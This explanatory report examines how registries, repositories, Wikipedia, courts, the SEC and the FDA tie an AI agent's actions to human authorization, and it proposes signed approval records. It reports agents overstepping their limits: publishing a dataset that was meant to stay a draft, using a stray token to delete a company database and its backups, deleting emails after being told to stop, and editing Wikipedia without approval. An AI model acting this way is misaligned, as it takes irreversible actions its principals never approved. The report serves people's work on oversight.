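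Ruth first has to configure PyPI to accept uploads only from the "release" environment. Otherwise the agent could delete the workflow line that names the environment, and the upload would go through without pausing for approval. With the setting in place, the altered workflow's identity token lacks the environment's name, so PyPI rejects it.

She also has to decide who can approve. GitHub accepts approvals from programs as well as from its website, so an agent with Ruth's token might approve its own release if Ruth is a reviewer. GitHub can prevent whoever started a release from approving it. The agent starts releases from Ruth's account, so if she turns this setting on, her co-author has to approve them. By default, GitHub also lets administrators skip the review, so she should turn that off and make sure the agent doesn't have administrator rights.

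Even then, outsiders learn little about the approval. The reviewer approves a workflow run but doesn't sign the package's digest. PyPI's information shows that the upload came from an environment called "release", but not whether that environment had any reviewers on the day. A journal editor trying to find out who approved version 1.4.1 would have to ask Ruth.

Staged publishing moves the decision to the registry. The workflow uploads the finished package, and the registry holds it until a maintainer releases it. The maintainer can therefore download and test the package, then approve exactly those files. In the Ultralytics case, a maintainer could have compared the staged package with the source code and found files that didn't belong. The registry is also the last system that can withhold the release, and no change to Ruth's workflow can remove the pause.

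GitHub, which owns npm, announced in December 2025 that it was working on staged publishing. The plan included a review period before a package goes live and approval by an owner who has logged in with a second factor, such as a security key. An agent therefore could not approve a release using only a token from an owner's laptop. For PyPI, a proposal called PEP 694 would let maintainers upload the files of a release, inspect them and then publish them together. It was first drafted in 2022 and was still a draft three years later. PEP 694 would not itself require a human to publish. An agent with a suitable token could stage a release and publish it a second later, so PyPI would need an additional rule about who may publish a staged release.

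A staged approval with a second factor would resemble the single-action approval that Ruth signed for her preprint, because in both cases one person approves one set of files for one destination. To turn it into an authorization record, the registry would have to publish a signed statement of the approval beside the package. Sigstore's log could hold such a statement without much change.

### Who does the extra work

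Each of these remedies takes time that maintainers say they don't have. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) links growth in contributions to open-source projects to the ease of generating code. One reviewer of the kernel's memory code stepped down because of the time poor AI patches took, and warned that "we're only at the start of this", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. Requiring a second human to approve every change makes the review queue longer. Many packages have only one maintainer, so there is no second person to approve changes.

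The Linux kernel's guidelines let maintainers decide how much effort a patch deserves. They can ask for more testing, give AI-heavy work a lower priority or reject it outright. Contributors must be able to defend everything they submit, which shifts some of the work back to the person who ran the agent. If a contributor can't do this, maintainers may reject the series without detailed review.

Others want software to do more of the reviewing. The kernel now has an AI reviewer called Sashiko, and Posch reports that developers have secured a budget to use Meta's models and run several leading models on each patch to filter out invented problems. This could save maintainers many hours, but it only checks the quality of the code. Checking Ruth's rounding fix for bugs would not reveal that she wanted to warn her users first.

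A project may also merge hundreds of changes for each version it publishes. A small project may not be able to require a person to read every change, but it can usually require one to approve each release. Release approval also works for a project with a single maintainer, provided that it needs something the agent can't use, such as a security key that Ruth has to touch. She could let software look for bugs and the agent write the release notes, and still be the only one able to publish version 1.4.1.

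## How do preprint servers, DOI registries and Wikipedia check authority?

A package registry can hold a release until a maintainer approves it, and a data repository could do the same for a dataset. Ruth's agent published her dataset on its own because her repository accepted a token that allowed both uploading and publishing. We will assume the repository is Zenodo, which documents both steps in some detail.

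### From a draft to a permanent name

Zenodo registers its DOIs with DataCite, where a DOI has one of three states. According to DataCite, the states differ as follows.

| State | Registered in the global lookup system | In DataCite's public search | Owner can delete it | Can become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | No | No | Yes | Registered or findable |
| Registered | Yes | No | No | Findable |
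| Findable | Yes | Yes | No | Registered |

A draft needs only a number, without a working web address or a description. DataCite doesn't consider it a DOI yet and advises against citing it. Once the DOI is registered or findable, even its spelling can't be changed (DataCite's *Can I delete or change my DOI name?*). If somebody creates a DOI by mistake or retracts the item, the remedy is to move the DOI from findable to registered, which removes it from public search but doesn't delete it. After the unchecked dataset came out, Ruth's co-author could at most hope to have its DOI hidden from search in this way.

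Zenodo also has its own draft stage, before it registers anything with DataCite. Its guide for programmers, *REST API*, explains that a depositor can reserve a DOI for a draft. Zenodo picks the final number then but registers it only on publication. The guide recommends this for people who need to cite a dataset in a manuscript before they publish the data, as Ruth did. Her agent could have put the reserved number in the manuscript and left the dataset unpublished. The link would not have worked until the dataset was published, but no reader would have tried it, because Ruth had asked her agent only to prepare the preprint.

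### Two permissions that usually come together

When Ruth creates a Zenodo token, she chooses between two permissions or ticks both. One is called "deposit:write" and the other "deposit:actions".

| What the agent tries to do | Permission it needs | Result with "deposit:write" alone |
|---|---|---|
| Create a draft, upload files, describe them | deposit:write | Allowed |
| Delete a draft | deposit:write | Allowed |
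| Publish a draft | deposit:actions | Refused |
| Reopen a published record for editing | deposit:actions | Refused |
| Start a new version of a published record | deposit:actions | Refused |

If Ruth had ticked only the first box, Zenodo would have rejected the agent's request to publish with a "403 Forbidden" error, and the dataset would have stayed a draft. As with Summer Yue's inbox, a narrower permission would have been enough to stop the agent, without a signed record. Zenodo's quick-start tutorial includes ticking both boxes because it ends with publishing a test record. Anyone who follows it and keeps the token for later, as Ruth did, has a token that can publish.

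The separation is less useful once Ruth wants the agent to publish something. Zenodo has no permission for a single dataset, so "deposit:actions" would let the agent publish any draft in her account. For a few datasets a year, it is probably best to keep the write-only token and have Ruth click "Publish" herself. She should still keep copies of her drafts, since the agent could delete them.

Zenodo also runs a practice site, the sandbox, which issues test DOIs. It requires a separate account and token, so an agent with only a sandbox token can't publish on the live site. Anthropic's model could move from a practice visa form to the real one because the real form required no credential.

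Even if Ruth does keep publication to herself, a published dataset suggests that somebody used her login on the website but doesn't prove that she did. Tarocco (2026), in *Session exposure incident (May 13–15, 2026)*, explains that Zenodo was adjusting its servers to cope with automated traffic, much of it from AI companies' data collectors. For two days in May 2026, the servers mistakenly stored some users' logged-in sessions and passed them to other visitors, who could then do whatever the account's owner could. One visitor accidentally published a record on another user's behalf.

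Zenodo searched about 5.8 million log entries and found roughly 3,000 accounts whose sessions had been reused from a different internet address. The same search would not distinguish Ruth from an agent on her laptop, because both use the same address.

### What a depositor can still change

According to *Manage files*, Zenodo lets depositors freely change or delete a published record for 30 days, even though it has a DOI. After that, Zenodo allows new files only in justified cases, such as copyright infringement or exposed personal data, and recommends publishing a new version instead.

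The programmers' guide, however, still states that Zenodo refuses to delete a published deposit. The guide may be out of date. If it is accurate for programs, an agent could publish a dataset through the programming interface, but Ruth would have to remove it on the website. If the agent published the dataset with the DOI of Ruth's article in the DOI field, only Zenodo's support team could correct it (*I accidentally used the paper DOI/wrong DOI for my upload* (2024)).

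*Can I edit records after they have been published?* states that the account that created a record can change its title and list of authors at any time. Ruth, or an agent with her full token, could therefore add a colleague's name two years after publication. An authorization record would expose the change if it included a digest of the original title and list of authors, because the new list would not match.

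### Who speaks for the authors

arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, relies on the submitter's word. Under its submission agreement, the submitter declares that he or she is an author, or a proxy whom arXiv has approved in advance, and that all the co-authors have consented. bioRxiv, the largest server for biology, also asks the submitter to vouch for the other authors. An agent logged in as Ruth could accept such terms for her. The server would then hold a declaration about her co-author's consent that no human had made.

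arXiv's stricter AI rules in 2026 were mainly about content. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked a language model's output. CERN Courier (2026) gives examples from arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, including citations to papers that don't exist and a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. Software flags suspect papers, and readers can report others. Banned authors can ask to return after a year, but arXiv may first ask for peer-reviewed papers, typically three. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, 2026).

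The ban rests on an older rule. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote that each author who signs a paper takes full responsibility for it, "irrespective of how the contents were generated" (quoted by Research Information). Sigurðsson adds that co-authors share responsibility only if they consented to the paper.

So consent matters most after something has gone wrong. If Ruth's agent posted a preprint with invented references, her co-author could face a ban and would have to convince arXiv that nobody had asked for their consent. It is hard to prove that a conversation never took place. If arXiv required signed consent from each author, a missing signature would show that the co-author had not agreed, and arXiv would not have posted the paper.

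Zenodo's policy, *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?*, goes further than arXiv's by making the depositor "together with the listed authors and creators" fully responsible for a record, with no condition about consent. Read literally, this lets a depositor make someone else responsible by typing their name, which Zenodo probably doesn't intend. The same policy bars AI tools from being listed as authors, partly because authorship requires the ability to consent to publication.

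Depositors should also disclose substantial AI use in the record's description, though Zenodo doesn't remove a record for non-disclosure alone. Neither this rule nor arXiv's ban would have caught Ruth's dataset, because the fault lay in publishing the data, which came from her own research and may have been entirely correct.

### Real names on papers their owners never approved

Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv has had several cases involving large scientific collaborations. In some, a member submitted a manuscript without the collaboration's internal clearance. In others, outsiders listed a collaboration as an author without telling it. arXiv treats adding an author without that person's knowledge as serious misconduct and would generally refer it to the institutions concerned.

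A collaboration can have thousands of members, so arXiv doesn't suspend them all for one bad submission. It lets the collaboration find the person responsible and impose the main penalty, and may suspend that person as well. This is sensible, but it happens after the paper is public. A member who skips the internal process has a real account and a real connection to the work, and lacks only the right to approve publication. Ruth's model record handled this case by having the server look up who could approve under her lab's rules. A collaboration could give arXiv one public key for its publication committee, and arXiv could refuse any paper in the collaboration's name that lacks the committee's signature, so nobody would have to collect thousands of approvals.

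Journals can have the same problem. The software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis found an apparently AI-generated article under Spinellis's own name in the *Global International Journal of Innovative Research*. *False authorship* (2025) reports Spinellis's investigation of the journal. Of the 53 articles with the fewest in-text citations, at least 48 appeared to be AI-generated, and some carried the names of researchers at prestigious institutions. Spinellis chose those 53 because they looked suspicious, so the result isn't a rate for the whole journal, and judgements about AI writing can be wrong. The false attribution to Spinellis is much more certain, because it rests on firsthand knowledge.

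The journal seems to have used respected names to improve its standing. A publisher like that has no reason to ask for proof of consent, and readers would have to insist on seeing it.

A search for the person could expose the made-up authors that *The Ghost Couple* counted at Zenodo, but a real name would pass. Zenodo's programming interface accepts authors as typed text, optionally with an ORCID, a public number that identifies a researcher. Ruth's agent can look up her co-author's number as easily as the name. A stronger check would require each listed author to log in to ORCID and confirm the deposit before it goes live. That would delay papers whenever an author was away, and an agent that controlled an author's account could still confirm the deposit.

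### An archive removed for its content

On June 19, 2026, Zenodo closed an account and removed all its records. The account holder, who publishes as Lee Sharks, ran a literary and theoretical project called the Crimson Hexagonal Archive. *Loud Exclusion at Repository Scale* (Sharks, 2026) provisionally put the loss at about 870 works with more than 1,060 DOIs. Three days later, *DOIs ≠ Permanent Identifiers* (Sharks, 2026) gave a count of 1,817 DOIs. Both counts are Sharks's own, but the larger one is plausible because Zenodo gives each deposit two DOIs, one for the version and one for the work as a whole.

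In the notice that Sharks reproduces, Zenodo called the submissions "substantially AI-generated without a verifiable research basis" and its decision final. The public page that replaced the archive gave the reason "content out of scope for repository". This seems to be a broader label for the same reason, because Zenodo's *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* lists AI-generated content without a verifiable research basis as one kind of out-of-scope content. Sharks objects that nobody explained how the two reasons fit together. Zenodo's AI policy also lists bulk submissions of AI-generated content as unacceptable.

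Sharks accepts that AI helped write much of the archive, but argues that it was based on human research. The archive included critical editions, a dataset of captured AI search summaries that had been downloaded over 1,000 times, and poems that Sharks says involved no AI. Sharks also complains that Zenodo didn't identify which records it had examined.

That last complaint has some merit. Zenodo's *How does Zenodo deal with spam?* describes a mix of automatic classification and human moderation, and acknowledges that the moderators are not domain experts and can't judge scientific quality. It is easier to judge whether a work has research behind it than whether that research is good, and a moderator might reasonably make the first judgment from a sample. But an outsider can't tell whether Zenodo applied its rule correctly without knowing which records it looked at.

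Authorization records would not have saved the archive, since nobody disputes that Sharks meant to publish it, but they might have helped the other people whose work was in it. According to Sharks, several independent writers and artists had contributed under licence agreements, and none of them heard from Zenodo before their work disappeared. Sharks also published under invented literary personas, and a later list of fifteen such names includes the surnames of two people whom Sharks had earlier described as separate contributors. An outsider could not have told from the author field which names belonged to real people. A signed consent from each contributor would have shown Zenodo whom to notify.

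Sharks found that 871 of the 1,817 DOIs no longer appeared in DataCite's public interface, and described their metadata as erased. The metadata may still exist. According to DataCite's *How can I detect removed records, including retractions, with the REST API?*, a DOI that moves from findable to registered disappears from the public interface, but DataCite members can still retrieve its record. This wouldn't explain why the other 946 DOIs stayed visible. Nearly all of those belonged to particular versions, so perhaps Zenodo's software changed the state of one DOI in each pair and missed the other.

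### What reviewers were told

In early 2025 two companies sent AI-written papers to workshops at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Researchers at Sakana AI selected three papers written by the company's system, The AI Scientist-v2, and submitted them to one workshop. The conference's leaders and the workshop's organizers had agreed to the experiment beforehand. The reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of Sakana's three papers scored high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it before publication, as planned.

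Intology also submitted papers by its own system, Zochi, to ICLR workshops, and reviewers accepted them. An ICLR spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that Intology had not informed the conference in advance, while Sakana had. Some academics objected that companies were using reviewers' unpaid work to test and advertise their products.

People at both companies had decided to submit, so neither system exceeded its authority. Authorization records for the two sets of papers would look much the same, with a named employee approving a particular file for a particular workshop. Only Sakana also had agreement from the people receiving the papers. A principal can authorize an agent to submit a paper, but can't consent on behalf of the volunteers who will read it. A conference that cares about this needs its own rule, such as requiring submitters to state on the form who or what wrote the paper.

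### Wikipedia asks before the bot starts

For years, the English-language Wikipedia has required approval for each bot its editors use and for each kind of task the bot does. It does so because bots edit pages automatically, and a bad one can damage thousands of articles before anyone notices.

Suppose Ruth wants a bot to repair dead links to her lab's datasets in articles about her field. The process goes roughly like this:

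1. Ruth creates a separate account for the bot and posts a public request. It names her as the operator and describes the task, the pages affected, the expected number of edits and whether a person will check each one.
2. Other editors ask questions and raise objections on the same page.
3. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a small group of experienced volunteers, allows a trial, often of a few dozen edits.
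4. The bot makes those edits and stops. Anyone can inspect them.
5. If the trial went well, the group approves the task, and the account receives a "bot" flag that lets editors filter its changes out of their lists.

If Ruth later wants the bot to correct spelling as well, she has to make another request. The page stays public, so a stranger who sees an odd edit can look up who runs the bot and compare the edit with the approved task. The journal editor who wondered about Ruth's dataset had no comparable record to check.

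This is a standing grant in plain language, and it contains much of what Ruth's signed record did: a responsible person, an agent, an action, a destination and often a limit on speed. It has no cryptographic signature, although Wikipedia's page history shows which account wrote each line. The larger difference is that Ruth can authorize her bot to act for her, but only Wikipedia's community can allow it to edit there. The approval page records both decisions.

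Of the steps in Wikipedia's bot approval process, the trial suits AI agents least. A conventional bot that repairs 50 links correctly will probably repair the next 5,000 the same way, because it follows fixed rules. An AI agent is less predictable, so 50 good edits are weaker evidence that the next will be good. Wikipedia's software also doesn't compare each edit with the approved task. An agent can even open an ordinary account and edit without approval, and Wikipedia relies on volunteers to detect it.

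In March 2026, Wikipedia editors blocked TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that had been writing and editing articles without bot approval. When editors questioned the account, the agent acknowledged that it was an AI. After the block, it published blog posts complaining that the editors had asked who was behind it instead of discussing the quality of its edits.

The editors' question was reasonable. They can't tell from accurate edits whom to contact if the next hundred are wrong, or whether that person has agreed to stay within a particular task. With a signed record from the operator, they would have known whom to contact, but the agent would still have needed the community's approval.

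Blocking an agent after it has started editing is tolerable on Wikipedia because the site keeps every earlier version of a page and any editor can restore one. It works less well on the dormant wikis that other agents have edited in bulk, where there may be nobody watching. Blocking an agent after it has registered a DOI is too late because the DOI is already permanent.

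## How do courts and regulators tie a filing to a person?

When Wikipedia's editors questioned TomWikiAssist, they wanted to know who was behind the account. Courts and regulators mostly settle that beforehand by giving filing accounts to known people and companies and holding them responsible for what is filed through those accounts. It is therefore easy to find someone responsible for a filing, but harder to tell whether that person agreed to it, because an agent using its principal's login leaves almost the same trace as the principal.

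### When the login is the signature

Lawyers file most papers in US federal courts electronically. Under Rule 5(d)(3)(C) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which the U.S. Supreme Court (2018) adopted with effect from that December, a paper has a person's signature if

Account ∧ Name ∧ Authorized

Courts tie a filing to a person when the paper came through that person's filing account, their name is in the signature block, and they authorized the filing. The court's system can check the account, and anyone can read the name, but the paper doesn't have to contain evidence that the person authorized it.

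The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Operational Impact Assessment of Amendments* (2018) contains another version of the rule, which refers only to "an authorized filing". The adopted text requires the account's owner to authorize the filing, so a client's approval would not be enough.

Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a paper and presents it to a court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it has no improper purpose, that its legal arguments are at least defensible, and that its factual claims have support or probably will have. The court can penalize a lawyer who violates the rule. A lawyer who authorizes a filing therefore vouches for its content as well as permitting the upload.

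Courts have long allowed lawyers to let other people upload their filings. *Only Attorneys & Pro Se Litigants May E-File*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, allows a lawyer to share a login with a paralegal or assistant. Under that court's *Local Rule 5-1*, the lawyer "retains full responsibility for any document so filed". *Local Rule 5-7* of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana and *RCFC Appendix E* of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims both restrict the login to the owner's "authorized agent".

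It is unclear how these rules apply to software. The California rule lets a lawyer authorize "another person", which an AI agent is not. But a court might see the agent as the lawyer's tool, like a web browser, and conclude that nobody else used the login.

Suppose a lawyer asks an agent to draft a motion for review, but the agent also files it. The filing system would record the lawyer's account, the time and the document. The Northern District of California presumes that the account's owner signed, so the lawyer would have to show otherwise, perhaps with a transcript of the request. If the lawyer succeeded, the motion would be unsigned. Rule 11 requires a court to strike an unsigned paper unless the lawyer promptly corrects the omission after learning of it, so the lawyer could still sign the motion or let the court strike it.

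By then the other side would probably have the motion. Under *Rule 5. Serving and Filing Pleadings and Other Papers* (CustomsMobile's copy, checked in May 2026), filing a paper through the court's system also serves it on registered users, and service is complete on filing. The rule also forbids clerks to refuse a paper solely because its form is wrong. A package registry could start rejecting releases that lack a signed approval, but a clerk probably couldn't reject motions for that reason unless the rules changed.

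### Who may file for a company

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs EDGAR, the system through which companies submit annual reports and other disclosures. Until recently, people could file with codes that belonged to the company. The SEC's *EDGAR Filer Access and Account Management* (2024) requires everyone who files to have a personal login and a role granted by the company, starting September 15, 2025. The SEC's *Understand EDGAR Next Roles* describes the roles as follows.

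| Role | What the person may do | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Account administrator | File, add or remove people, let another organization file | 2 to 20 (one is enough for an individual or one-person company) |
| User | File | Up to 500 |
| Technical administrator | Create the company's token for software connections | 2 to 20, if the company uses its own connection |
| Delegated administrator | File on behalf of a client, choose delegated users | All account administrators of the organization the client chose |
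| Delegated user | File on behalf of a client | Chosen by the delegated administrators |

Once a year, an account administrator must confirm that the company has authorized everyone on its list. This check matters because the login proves little about identity. Users get the login from Login.gov, a government sign-in service, by giving an email address, choosing a password and setting up a second factor such as a code sent to a phone. EDGAR users don't have to provide a passport or driving licence, so the SEC depends on the company to know who is behind each address.

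Companies can also file through software, which usually has to present two tokens. One represents the company and lasts up to a year. The other represents an individual and expires 30 days after that person creates it. Creating it requires the second factor, but the software can then file without another login. One login can therefore cover a month of filings, including some that nobody had planned at the time.

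During the rulemaking, the software company Workiva asked for a token that would represent an organization instead of a person. The SEC refused because it wanted to know which individual was filing. But an AI agent can use an individual's token too, and EDGAR would then attribute its filings to that individual. The agent might not break an access rule, because the SEC's ban on sharing logins refers to "other individuals" and the tokens exist so that software can file.

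The tokens also do not limit what the software may file. Another commenter, Block Transfer, proposed separate permissions for the major forms, so that a firm hired to report insiders' share trades could not also submit the company's annual report. The SEC answered that such permissions would be difficult to administer because EDGAR accepts 525 types of submission. It preferred to notify a company's account administrators whenever another organization files on the company's behalf, so that they can withdraw that organization's authority if they object. As in many of the incidents described earlier, the company would learn of a mistaken filing only after it had been submitted.

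### The signature page in the company's files

Permission to submit a document is separate from the signatures in it. An annual report includes executives' typed names, which an agent can type as easily as a person can. The eCFR's *§ 232.302 Signatures* requires each signatory to sign a separate "authentication document" adopting the typed signature, before or at the time of filing. The company must keep this document for five years and give the SEC a copy on request.

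A signatory can sign an authentication document electronically after first signing by hand an agreement that the electronic signature is equivalent to a handwritten one. BCLP's *SEC Allows Electronic Signatures in Authentication Documents* (2020) lists the requirements for the signing process, including a time stamp and a credential that establishes the individual's identity. According to an SEC release that Law360 reproduces, the authentication document exists "for evidentiary purposes".

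If an agent filed the annual report with a finance manager's token, EDGAR would show a valid submission by that manager. The SEC could ask for the executives' authentication documents. If the company had none, or if their time stamps were later than the filing, the company would have trouble showing that the executives had signed. In court, by contrast, the login counts as the lawyer's signature, and the lawyer has to disprove it.

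But the rule lets an executive sign a signature page alone, and that page doesn't have to include a digest of the report. The agent could change a revenue figure after the executive signs without changing the signature page. Ruth's model record avoids this by including the digest of the exact file.

### A signature that states its meaning

eCFR's *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* contains the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 1997 rules for electronic records kept by drug makers and other companies it regulates. Under eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations*, a signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship.

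Recording the meaning of a signature is useful because people sign for different reasons. If Ruth's data repository had a similar rule, its records could show that her co-author had signed to confirm reading the dataset and had not yet approved its publication. A Git signature or an EDGAR token can't show that difference.

Under eCFR's *§ 11.100 General requirements*, each signature belongs to one individual, nobody else may use it, and the organization must verify the individual's identity before assigning it. According to eLeaP, a software vendor, signing also requires two components, such as an ID and a password, unless the system uses biometrics, and each signature must be linked to its record. The link is meant to stop people from moving a genuine signature to another document.

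Suppose a quality manager gives an agent both components so that it can prepare batch records, and the agent approves a batch for release. The record would link the manager's name, the correct time and the word "approval" to the right batch, although the manager had approved nothing. The company would have broken the rule against letting anyone else use the signature, but an FDA inspector would need other evidence to discover this, such as an approval made a second after the file was opened or on a day when the manager was away. The company would then have to explain how the signature got there.

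The FDA does not let companies shift this responsibility to an agent. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes a company that distributed drugs without first checking that its manufacturing process worked reliably. The company told inspectors that it didn't know about this requirement because its AI agent had not identified it, but the FDA did not accept that as an excuse.

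In May, National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reported remarks by Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA's drug centre. Davis said an expert from the company's quality unit must review, clear and authorize any output from an AI agent before anyone acts on it. Read strictly, that would require a single-action approval for every output, including trivial suggestions. This is an official's statement and not a regulation, so companies may reasonably wonder how strictly the FDA would enforce it.

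### When the law treats an agent's act as yours

Outside these specialized systems, most US states apply the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute, to electronic business. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that a person uses to start an action or respond to one without an individual's review. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human looks at the terms.

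Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". Anyone can prove this by any means, including showing that a security procedure such as a login worked. The drafters' official comments count the acts of an electronic agent as the acts of the person using it, because the agent is that person's tool. The comments also discuss the possibility of programs that learn from experience and act autonomously, and leave courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

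On this view, a court would probably treat the publication of Ruth's dataset as her act, even though she had asked for a draft. If a stranger had stolen her token, she could argue that neither she nor any tool of hers had published it. Even when an act is attributed to a person, its legal effect under section 9 of UETA depends on the circumstances and any agreement between the parties. UETA also covers only transactions between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, so it is a poor fit for something like an anonymous police tip.

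The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Under this law, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies between them. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

The model law also covers unexpected actions by an agent. Suppose Ruth's agent orders 10,000 laboratory kits when she wanted ten. The supplier may not rely on the order if Ruth could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. An authorization record would make this much easier to argue, because a supplier that had received a signed limit of ten could hardly claim to have thought she wanted 10,000. However, the model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, and it applies to contracts,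 not filings with a regulator.

### What a human agent's principal would owe

Agency law has dealt with overreach by human agents for centuries, and it separates questions that a login does not distinguish. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a standard summary of US agency law, describes several ways an agent's act can bind a principal.

An agent has **actual authority** to do something if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. If Ruth had asked a human assistant for a draft, the assistant would not have had actual authority to publish it.

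**Apparent authority** exists if an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and that belief comes from something the principal did. If Ruth had introduced the assistant to the repository's staff as the person who publishes her data, they could have relied on that introduction even if she had privately told the assistant to stop at a draft.

An authorization record would narrow apparent authority, because a repository that had received a record for "drafts only" could not reasonably believe that the agent was allowed to publish. That protects Ruth, but it also means the repository has to read and obey the record, so some services may prefer not to receive one.

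**Ratification** is approval given after the act. Suppose Ruth discovers the published dataset the next morning, knows what happened, and cites it in a grant application instead of objecting. She may have ratified the publication, and the law would then generally treat it as though she had authorized it from the start. She can't ratify without knowing the important facts, and she can't accept the citation while disowning the rest of the act. She also can't ratify for her co-author, who had not finished checking the data.

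Ratification, or approval after the fact, can have the same legal effect as prior approval, but it doesn't show that the person had agreed when the agent acted. A record should therefore show both when the agent acted and when the person agreed. A lawyer can add a missing signature to a court filing if they do so promptly, but an SEC signatory has to sign the authentication document by the time of filing.

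### Where the comparison with an employee fails

According to the *Restatement*, a computer program can't legally be a principal or an agent and is an instrument of the people who use it. Agency also requires the agent's consent, and software can't give legally valid consent. The vocabulary of agency law is still helpful for describing AI agents, but some of its rules don't apply to them.

A human agent who claims authority they don't have may have to compensate the person who relied on the claim. An AI agent has no money and can't be sued, so the loss has to fall on the principal, the operator, the developer or the person who relied on the claim. Agency law alone doesn't determine how they should share the loss.

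Actual authority is also difficult to apply, because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed. A court can question a human assistant under oath about that belief. A model produces written reasoning, but Anthropic's later experiments on the PyPI upload suggest that such reasoning can be a poor guide to why the model acted. A court would probably do better to ask how a reasonable person would have understood the instruction, so the instruction's exact wording matters more.

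A human assistant normally signs their own name or writes "for Ruth", but Ruth's agent used her token. Nothing showed the repository that an agent was involved, so the usual test for apparent authority doesn't quite fit. A court might still hold her responsible for being careless with the token. If the agent had its own key, as in Ruth's model record, the key would at least show that somebody was acting for her.

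### "What do we do about the tool?"

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), strongly supports treating AI agents as instruments. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports his remarks at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. Ferguson said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" He regards language that makes agents sound human as an attempt to shield companies from liability, and he wants to use existing laws before writing new ones.

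According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Ferguson also said that when companies had blamed a system for escaping human control, audit trails later showed it had done what it was told. That claim goes too far, and Brinsa gives a counterexample from April. A coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had explicit safety rules but used an access token it found in an unrelated file to delete the company's live database and backups in about nine seconds. Summer Yue's agent likewise kept deleting emails after she had told it to stop.

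Ferguson's conclusion about responsibility can still hold in these cases. PocketOS's agent disobeyed its instructions, but people had left a powerful token where the agent could use it, and the cloud provider did not ask for confirmation. It is harder to say which of those people should pay. In a 2024 dissent, Ferguson argued that the maker of an AI writing tool was not liable merely because customers could misuse it, so treating an agent as a tool does not automatically make its developer responsible.

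Zweifel-Keegan reads Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" as creating a de facto federal standard that would require companies to keep tamper-proof logs of who authorized a task, what permissions they granted and what limits applied. Such logs would be close to an authorization record, but the requirement is Zweifel-Keegan's inference. Brinsa points out that no statute, rule or court decision yet supports Ferguson's position. The FTC may test it soon, since the agency has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

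Criminal law is harder to apply. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are not well equipped to deal with agents. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies only if a person accessed a computer intentionally. If the agent is only a tool and its user never intended the break-in, prosecutors may have nobody to charge. An authorization record could help the prosecution or the defense by showing whether the user had approved access to that computer.

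### The White House's disclosure demand

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson helps lead, issued its disclosure order on October 9. According to the statement in Curi and colleagues, AI companies must also cooperate with law enforcement and keep the same failures from happening again. The task force called this process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation".

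The statement cites no statute, and Curi and colleagues note that it does not specify the consequences for a company that fails to comply. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, which President Trump has called "morally binding". The demand may still work, because companies have many reasons to stay on good terms with the government, but its legal force is uncertain.

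More detail may come from the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force on AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, it adopted its charter on October 15 and has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. One of its leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system for AI companies. The task force also commissioned a report that will cover "model control and accountability", but it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its October 15 meeting.

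A reporting system will need to define an incident. A definition limited to hacks and other obvious harm might leave out an unauthorized but accurate filing. Companies could apply a definition that covers every act outside an agent's authority only if they knew what that authority was, and the October statement does not require them to record it.

### Logging and oversight in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require a system's provider and the organization using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

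Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-trust it, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Most of the agents discussed so far would fall outside these duties. The high-risk list includes systems that help officials examine visa applications or help judges interpret the law, but not agents that fill in a visa application for an applicant or file documents for a lawyer. Even for a high-risk system, the general duty is to log events that help people spot risks and monitor the system, and those logs need not record what a principal had authorized.

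The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, and the logs must identify those people. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring an authorization record for each action.

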